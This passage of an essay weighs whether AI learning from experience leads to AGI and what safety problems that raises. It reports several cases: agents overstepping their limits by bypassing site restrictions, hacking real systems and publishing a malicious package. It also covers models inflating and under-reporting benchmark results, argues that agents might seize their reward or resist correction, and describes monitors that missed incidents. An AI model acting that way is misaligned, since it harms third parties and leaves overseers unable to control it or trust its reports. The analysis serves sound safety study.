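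Trained systems are also far from optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, answers part of the objection by showing that similar results hold for many agents that aren't optimal, provided that changing their goals would redirect them towards different outcomes. But neither result describes which goals training produces, so neither gives the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown.

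The theorem shows that an agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown. A designer who gives a capable, far-sighted agent a reward without considering shutdown should expect it to prefer staying on. In the robot's world, avoiding shutdown only means walking down a corridor, and the theorem does not address whether an agent would resist people who tried to stop it.

### The argument that an agent would seize its reward

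The textbook formalism assumes that an agent can't change how its reward is calculated, but in a real machine the calculation is a physical process that the agent might be able to affect. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would affect it.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has learned how to get the maximum reward without improving the world. It then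 has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card, and to keep using resources to make removal less likely. The argument for this conclusion depends on six premises.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do | An agent can be superhuman at its task and have no hypotheses about cameras, as a chess engine does |
| It understands what it could gain by testing them, and acts on this | Trained agents often explore badly, and developers can discourage experiments |
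| It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the camera is what counts | Reward may shape the agent's behaviour without becoming its goal, or human text may favour the intended reading |
| The test costs little | People may notice the test and switch the agent off |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably find some way to intervene | Developers can limit its actions and isolate the reward |
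| An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | People control the hardware and can use other AI systems, so winning may not be possible |

The fifth objection is weaker for an agent that talks to people, because it can persuade them to do things it can't do itself. The strength of the fourth depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box usually reads 0.6. If the box determines the reward, the test loses the agent one step's reward. If the camera does, the card gains 0.4 at every step, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40 in total when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%. For an agent that maximizes only the next reward, the threshold is 60%.

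The third premise is the most disputed. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that in most reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training rule uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The can-collecting robot learned to walk to the kitchen because it had found cans there. A more capable robot that learned to pursue cans in the same way might consider tampering with its can counter and reject the plan because it would yield no cans. Training would also never have strengthened tampering, since the robot had never done it.

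Whether an agent has reward as its goal depends on its design. AIXI does, because it ranks plans by predicted reward, and MuZero's search is similar. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents that learn from experience should plan with world models that predict reward, which puts their proposal closer to the agents that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe than to those Turner describes. Language models trained by reinforcement learning fit Turner's account better, but their cheating on tests shows that training can strengthen behaviour aimed at the measure instead of the task.

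The argument therefore gives serious reason to worry about far-sighted agents that plan explicitly for reward, but it is much less secure as a prediction about every advanced system. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne treat the premises as open to dispute and discuss designs that might avoid some of them, such as agents that imitate people or plan only a short way ahead.

### Silver and Sutton's three safety benefits

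Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, but claim it could also make agents safer in three ways.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its environment changes, whereas a fixed system might carry on regardless. It could adjust to a pandemic, work around broken hardware, or change course when it notices that its behaviour worries or upsets people. Noticing this is an advantage if the agent's reward falls when people are upset, but an agent without such a reward could use the same perception to hide whatever upset them. The ability to work around broken hardware also carries a risk, since a blocked website and a faulty connection can look much the same to an agent that needs the data behind them.

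The second benefit is that people can correct the reward. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent told to make paperclips, whose reward function could change in response to signs of human concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Whether the agent would accept the change depends on what it is maximising. If it plans to maximise its current reward, and by that measure expects a return of 10 without the correction but only 6 with it, it would give up as much as 4 of that return to prevent the correction.

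Silver and Sutton also suggest viewing human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the adjustable reward as only a means of achieving it. An agent with this objective has no reason to resist a correction that will improve the feedback. But it has a reason to control the feedback itself, so the argument about the camera applies to the feedback instead. Both versions therefore face Byrnes's objection that corrections stop working once an agent can foresee and work around them.

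The third benefit is that physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which Silver and Sutton think may naturally limit the pace of AI self-improvement. This limit applies only where progress needs physical experiments. An agent can test code, search for proofs and run many machine-learning experiments entirely on computers, and those are the activities most directly involved in improving AI.

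Slow results can make mistakes harder to correct. If a treatment causes harm only after five years, the user won't complain until then, and by that time the agent may have recommended it to thousands of people.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before release and then keep its weights fixed, so the model that people use is the one that passed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that many safety methods depend on this. A system that keeps learning after release can drift from the tested version, even if nobody tries to corrupt it.

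The two-weight unit that forgot its first task illustrates this. Suppose it screens requests and refuses any that produce an output above 0.7. In testing, it outputs 1 for a dangerous request and correctly refuses it. Once in use, it learns its second task, which is to output 0 for a harmless request. As before, this lowers its output on the first task to 0.5. The unit now accepts the dangerous request, although it learned only the correct output for a different one.

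Drift can also change the concepts that a rule relies on. For example, a model that has learned to refuse to help with deception may keep that rule but apply it to different requests if later experience changes what it classifies as deception. Notes can also cause drift, since changing them changes how a frozen model acts, but people can at least read them.

Developers could repeat their tests after every update, but this gets harder as updates become more frequent. A company that updated its model every two hours would have to finish each round of tests within two hours. The LessWrong essay also predicts that businesses will pay for copies of a model that keep learning from company documents and code. Because each copy would learn different things, each would need its own tests.

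The essay expects safety work to rely more on monitoring systems in use, limiting what they can change about themselves, and investigating failures. Limits are probably the most dependable of these where they are practical, because the fixed parts of a system can't drift. But an agent that needs to learn a great deal can't have most of its weights frozen.

### What agents have done so far

Today's leading models mostly have fixed weights when in use, so they provide little evidence about drift. They do provide evidence about agents that pursue a task beyond its intended limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

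- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

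One would expect an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles to get around a fee or a tool's limits. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. This is harder to explain as an attempt to get around a restriction. An agent could do it by filling in a form carelessly, without any ambitious plan.

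The more serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. In September, Anthropic published a detailed study of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during such exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

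In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

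Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its behavior, Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the environment looked more real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

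The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often in reruns with signs that it did not. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns.

Mythos 5 also acted outside its limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%). The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

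These cases are good evidence that a model can pursue an assigned task through a long chain of sub-goals, including getting money and accounts, and ignore harm along the way. This resembles the behaviour one would expect from the option-keeping theorem, but Mythos 5 looked for resources that its immediate plan needed and did not build up options for their own sake. The cases don't show that the models were maximising reward. The research model abandoned its task, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked other systems only after it had tried and failed to end the exercise.

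Anthropic's September study also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different problem, in which a model acts against the user's instructions because of a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model. The distinction matters for prevention because clearer limits and better isolation can help with a model that pursues its task too hard, but a model with a competing goal might look for ways around both.

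The incidents also show that pre-release tests are hard to rely on, even when the weights stay fixed. Anthropic's tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because none combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a new test with both features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

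Monitoring had mixed results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In the September study, Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors for agents that learn in use would therefore need to check the agents' actions as well as their reasoning.

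### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It reasons that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour should cause little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

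Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

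Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game them. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited abilities, it will become less reassuring as they improve. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

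## The argument that learning from experience leads to AGI

The seriousness of these safety problems depends partly on how capable such agents could become. Silver, Sutton and Javed expect agents that learn from experience to become generally intelligent. One can put their case, which they make across several essays and interviews, as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human data can't take AI all the way to general intelligence.
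2. An agent's own experience can supply what human data lacks.
3. An agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough world will develop general ability.
4. Researchers can overcome the known obstacles, such as forgetting and weak long-range planning.
5. Learning from experience is therefore a path to AGI.

The conclusion would still follow without the premise about the limits of human data. If experience can supply the knowledge and reward can turn it into general ability, then learning from experience can lead to AGI, even if imitating text can too. The limits of human data matter for the stronger claim that experience is the only path, but that claim also requires all other approaches to fail. Showing that experience is the fastest path would require comparing how quickly different approaches are advancing, and none of the premises does this.

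### How much of intelligence is language?

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues that AI researchers have often built human knowledge into their systems when they should have worked on methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They let developers use enormous computing power on internet text, but that text is finite, so he expects reliance on it to eventually hold the models back.

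He calls the models' command of language an amazing scientific breakthrough, but his rough judgement is that skilled use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". The rest includes perceiving, moving, forming new concepts and planning with them. Even speech depends on things nobody can teach in words. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to discover which muscles to move to say it. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, he would make a different sound, because their bodies differ.

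An interviewer objected that squirrels are very good at jumping but can't prove theorems. Sutton replied that some seemingly advanced tasks are easy for computers, while ordinary ones, such as moving and seeing, are hard. That is a good reason not to equate intelligence with schoolwork. But if AGI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, it may not need much of what a squirrel does well, and language models would then cover more than a quarter of what is required. Sutton's case is stronger for concepts and planning, because scientists need them as much as squirrels do.

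Few developers now rely on imitation alone. Genewein and colleagues think training on data that AI systems generate through interaction, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage of good data fairly smoothly. People who expect the current approach to continue can therefore accept that experience supplies what text lacks. They disagree with Sutton mainly about whether a system can get enough experience before release or has to keep learning afterwards.

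### Reward is enough

The premise about reward comes from a DeepMind paper that Sutton co-wrote (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). *Reward is enough* proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving a single goal, maximising reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory or social skill.

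Silver and colleagues expect the same broad abilities to emerge from many different rewards, provided the world is complicated enough, so a designer would not have to reward each ability separately. This goes further than the reward hypothesis, which holds only that a reward can express any goal. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machinery and even set up a company.

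The can-collecting robot shows why the abilities an agent needs depend more on its world than on its reward. In a building with three states, the robot needed to store only three numbers. In a building where people moved the cans, locked doors and answered questions, a robot with the same reward would earn more of it if it could remember, predict what people do and talk to them.

"Reward is Enough" makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The hypothesis is that behaviour that maximises reward in a rich world would be intelligent. The conjecture is that powerful reinforcement learning agents will learn such behaviour in practice. Only the conjecture offers a path to AGI. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience this learning would take, and they acknowledge that it fails in some artificial environments. For example, a robot rewarded for collecting cans might never discover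 that talking to people would help it collect more, and might keep collecting only the cans it can already reach.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that the paper repeatedly asserts it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as an account of animals, since one can describe almost any behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward. The conjecture about artificial agents is easier to test, because researchers can build an agent, give it one simple reward and see which abilities appear. AlphaZero passed a narrow version of this test by discovering many parts of Go strategy from wins and losses alone, but no agent has yet done the same in a world nearly as varied as ours.

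In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the idea to economists' view of people as maximisers of gain and finds that it overlaps with radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had already pointed out that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism in that an agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of the world.

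### Is one number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that intelligence involves maximising reward, but argue that an intelligent agent has several conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each instead of a single number.

Their mathematical argument concerns weighted sums. Suppose a household robot can spend the day in one of three ways, and its owner scores each for cleanliness and quiet.

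| How the robot spends the day | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums all day | 10 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Vacuums while everyone is out | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is w × cleanliness + (1 − w) × quiet, vacuuming while everyone is out earns 4 whatever the value of w. One of the other two options always earns at least 5, so no choice of w will make the robot pick the compromise. An owner who judges each day by its worse score would still prefer the compromise.

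The example rules out weighted sums but not all single-number rewards. The designer could reward the robot at the end of each day with the smaller of the two scores, and it would then choose the compromise. But if the slightest gain in safety outweighs any gain in cleanliness, and both can vary continuously, no single-number reward can rank all the outcomes correctly.

Separate rewards also make it easier to change goals. A robot that receives both scores can learn how to be quiet even while its owner cares only about cleanliness. If a baby arrives, the robot can switch to working quietly almost at once. A robot that has seen only the combined reward has no record of which actions were quiet, so it has to learn again.

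Vamplew and colleagues find support for their view in biology. Hunger makes the brain value food more, and thirst makes it value drink more, so even if the brain compares food and drink on a single scale, their relative values keep changing. This doesn't settle the matter, because a single reward can also depend on the agent's state. For example, the robot's designer could make a can worth more when the store is nearly empty.

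They concede that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate and develop some use of language. They also accept that an agent with one reward might build its own internal objectives, but they think it more practical to design them in. Their agents would still learn from experience, so their objection revises the proposed path to AGI more than it rules it out.

Vamplew and colleagues object more strongly to pursuing general intelligence with a single reward at all. They point out that the pebble collector, which Silver and colleagues present as an encouraging example, closely resembles the runaway paperclip-making agent. If an agent could become generally intelligent by pursuing almost any reward, it could do so by pursuing a terrible one, so the argument's conclusion would be a reason for alarm if it were true.

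### What evolution and culture did

People are the best evidence that general intelligence can come from experience, but they don't start from nothing. A 20-year-old who has slept eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours. MuZero used about 93,000 hours of play to learn a single Atari game. People learn far more from a similar amount of experience, partly because evolution shaped their brains and other people taught them much of what they know.

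Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward, which evolution maximised over many generations. On this view, evolution may explain a baby's brain, and trial and error may explain how that brain develops into an adult's.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that an animal's objectives differ from what evolution selects for. Evolution selects for reproduction, while an animal pursues food, warmth and company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Evolution's role also raises a practical problem for building AGI. If evolution counts as part of the learning, human intelligence required the experience of an immense number of lives. Otherwise, an artificial agent needs something else to give it a start comparable to the one evolution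 gave humans.

In the Sequoia interview, the investor Alfred Lin said that the human brain had hardly evolved in 10,000 years, and that people now know more because they can learn what earlier generations discovered. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience, but he asked whether a person from 1,000 years ago could acquire modern skills if exposed to modern life. If so, as seems likely, culture supplies much of what people know but not their ability to learn it.

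This answers the objection about culture well, but it doesn't account for what evolution contributed. The human case is therefore better evidence for learning from experience with a rich starting point than for learning from scratch. Pretraining on human text could provide such a starting point for a model, since it gives the model a great deal of knowledge and some ability to learn from new examples before reinforcement learning begins.

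### Forecasts about continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that language models' inability to learn continually was a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He called it a major bottleneck and predicted that nobody would remove it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast.

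The best argument for this view comes from ordinary jobs. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but learns how the organisation works, which mistakes matter and whom to ask. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls Patel's worry the problem of the "perpetual first-day intern". A model can have more general knowledge than any employee and still not retain what it learned on the job the day before.

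Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Their optimism has some historical support, because more computing power and better training have sometimes overcome problems that critics considered fundamental to language models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a position in between, thinking the solution was three to five big papers away.

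With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in the sense that Patel had in mind. Leading models' weights still mostly stay fixed during use, and nobody has shown a model learning a job over months as an employee does. But models have rapidly become better at learning from practice. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complicated board game and reported that AI struggled to learn from experience. More recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Someone who cares only about whether performance improves could call that a partial success, though ten games is very little experience compared with months on a job.

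Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting its memories. Today, people still do most of the data gathering and problem definition. Liu also warned that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which part caused a mistake.

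Another obstacle is that training data contains few examples of people learning from experience. A commenter on the *Overhang* essay notes that most long training texts are books and documents, which don't show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over time. Reinforcement learning could teach this skill if high rewards depended on it, but it is expensive, and there are few open-ended environments whose rewards an agent can't exploit.

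Even if all these obstacles can be overcome, doing so may take a long time. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said in June 2025 that language models would come to look like a "momentary fixation", but he also expected superintelligent agents to take several decades to create. Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, so this isn't a forecast for AGI, but it does show that someone can be confident in learning from experience without expecting it to succeed soon.

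### Does AGI need continual learning?

Whether AGI requires learning from experience depends partly on how AGI is defined. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that compares an AI system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. One of these is storing new information in long-term memory, so a system that couldn't do this would score at most 90%, however good it was at everything else. By their definition, a system therefore needs some form of lasting learning to fully reach AGI. They regard a very long context window as a workaround that hides the lack of this ability.

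If AGI is defined only by the tasks a system can perform, a system might qualify without continual learning. The *Overhang* essay draws an analogy with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying the way birds flap their wings, and longer contexts and better notes might likewise substitute for continual learning without changing any weights. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually, which could be true even if they fell short of AGI.

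How useful notes are depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose an agent reads and writes 200,000 tokens each working day. A context window of 1 million tokens would hold everything from one week. A year of 250 working days would produce 50 million tokens, so the agent would have to compress its experience to a fiftieth of its length or search for what it needed. Either method should work for facts, but less well for skills that are hard to write down, such as reading medical scans.

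Javed gives an example of learning that written notes seem unlikely to replace. Some people lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. They have to relearn the skill without the sense it relied on, and a reminder to look down would not be enough. It is less clear whether office work and science often require such extensive relearning.

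Developers can also do some of the learning for a system. If a company retrains its model every few months on the mistakes of earlier versions, the product improves from experience even though no copy learns while in use. But this approach, like Cursor's pooled updates, mainly suits lessons that many users share. A frozen model could therefore match people on most tasks that last days and still fall behind them in a job that takes years to learn. Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on the definition.

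### A path, the only path or the fastest

The claim that learning from experience is a path to AGI is plausible. Its weakest part is the conjecture that a practical agent could get enough experience to learn general ability. This is much easier to believe if the agent starts from a pretrained model.

The claim that experience is the only path to AGI is harder to defend if the definition of experience stays fixed. Under the broad definition that Silver and Sutton used in 2025, a language model that learns from checked answers is already learning from experience, and nearly every leading laboratory is already following this path. The claim is then probably true, but it rules out only pure imitation. If experience has to change a system's weights throughout its life, as Sutton now requires, the claim is far more ambitious. Its defenders would have to show that no combination of pretraining,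 reinforcement learning and notes could be enough, and they have not done so.

Many researchers have shared Sutton's suspicion that current approaches are missing something. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result doesn't show that they thought lifelong learning was the missing part, and the survey came before the advances of 2026.

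Genewein and colleagues think that AGI may be within reach within the next decade. They think current progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that the current approach might equally reach its limits by then. Language models have an obvious advantage in how soon they might lead to AGI, since they already do useful work and attract most of the money. Sutton and Javed's alternative still needs several unsolved parts to work together.

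AI systems might also find those missing parts themselves. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). This means that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level request, under human supervision. If such systems became good enough at research, the quickest way to build an agent that learns throughout its life might be to have a language model invent it.

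*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models could do this kind of inventing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and the task of finding a new way to train a model after pretraining. The researchers compared the models' results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, so the task was to invent a better way for AI to learn from experience.

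On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method has no effect. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

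Newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, without disclosing this, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace human researchers in October 2026, but the test used only one human discovery for comparison. The result is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because completing an assigned task is easier than inventing a method. It may not hold for long. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

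Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of invention. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, physicists already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The system would have to find the right new concepts rather than prove an existing conjecture.

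Javed also uses Einstein to make a similar point. In his view, a scientist like Einstein first absorbs what the culture knows, then forms new abstractions and plans with them, and current systems completely lack this skill. If a system trained only on text from before 1911 passed Hassabis's test, Javed would be wrong about that, and the case that human data limits what systems can achieve would be much weaker. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, and the system might fail simply from a lack of training data.
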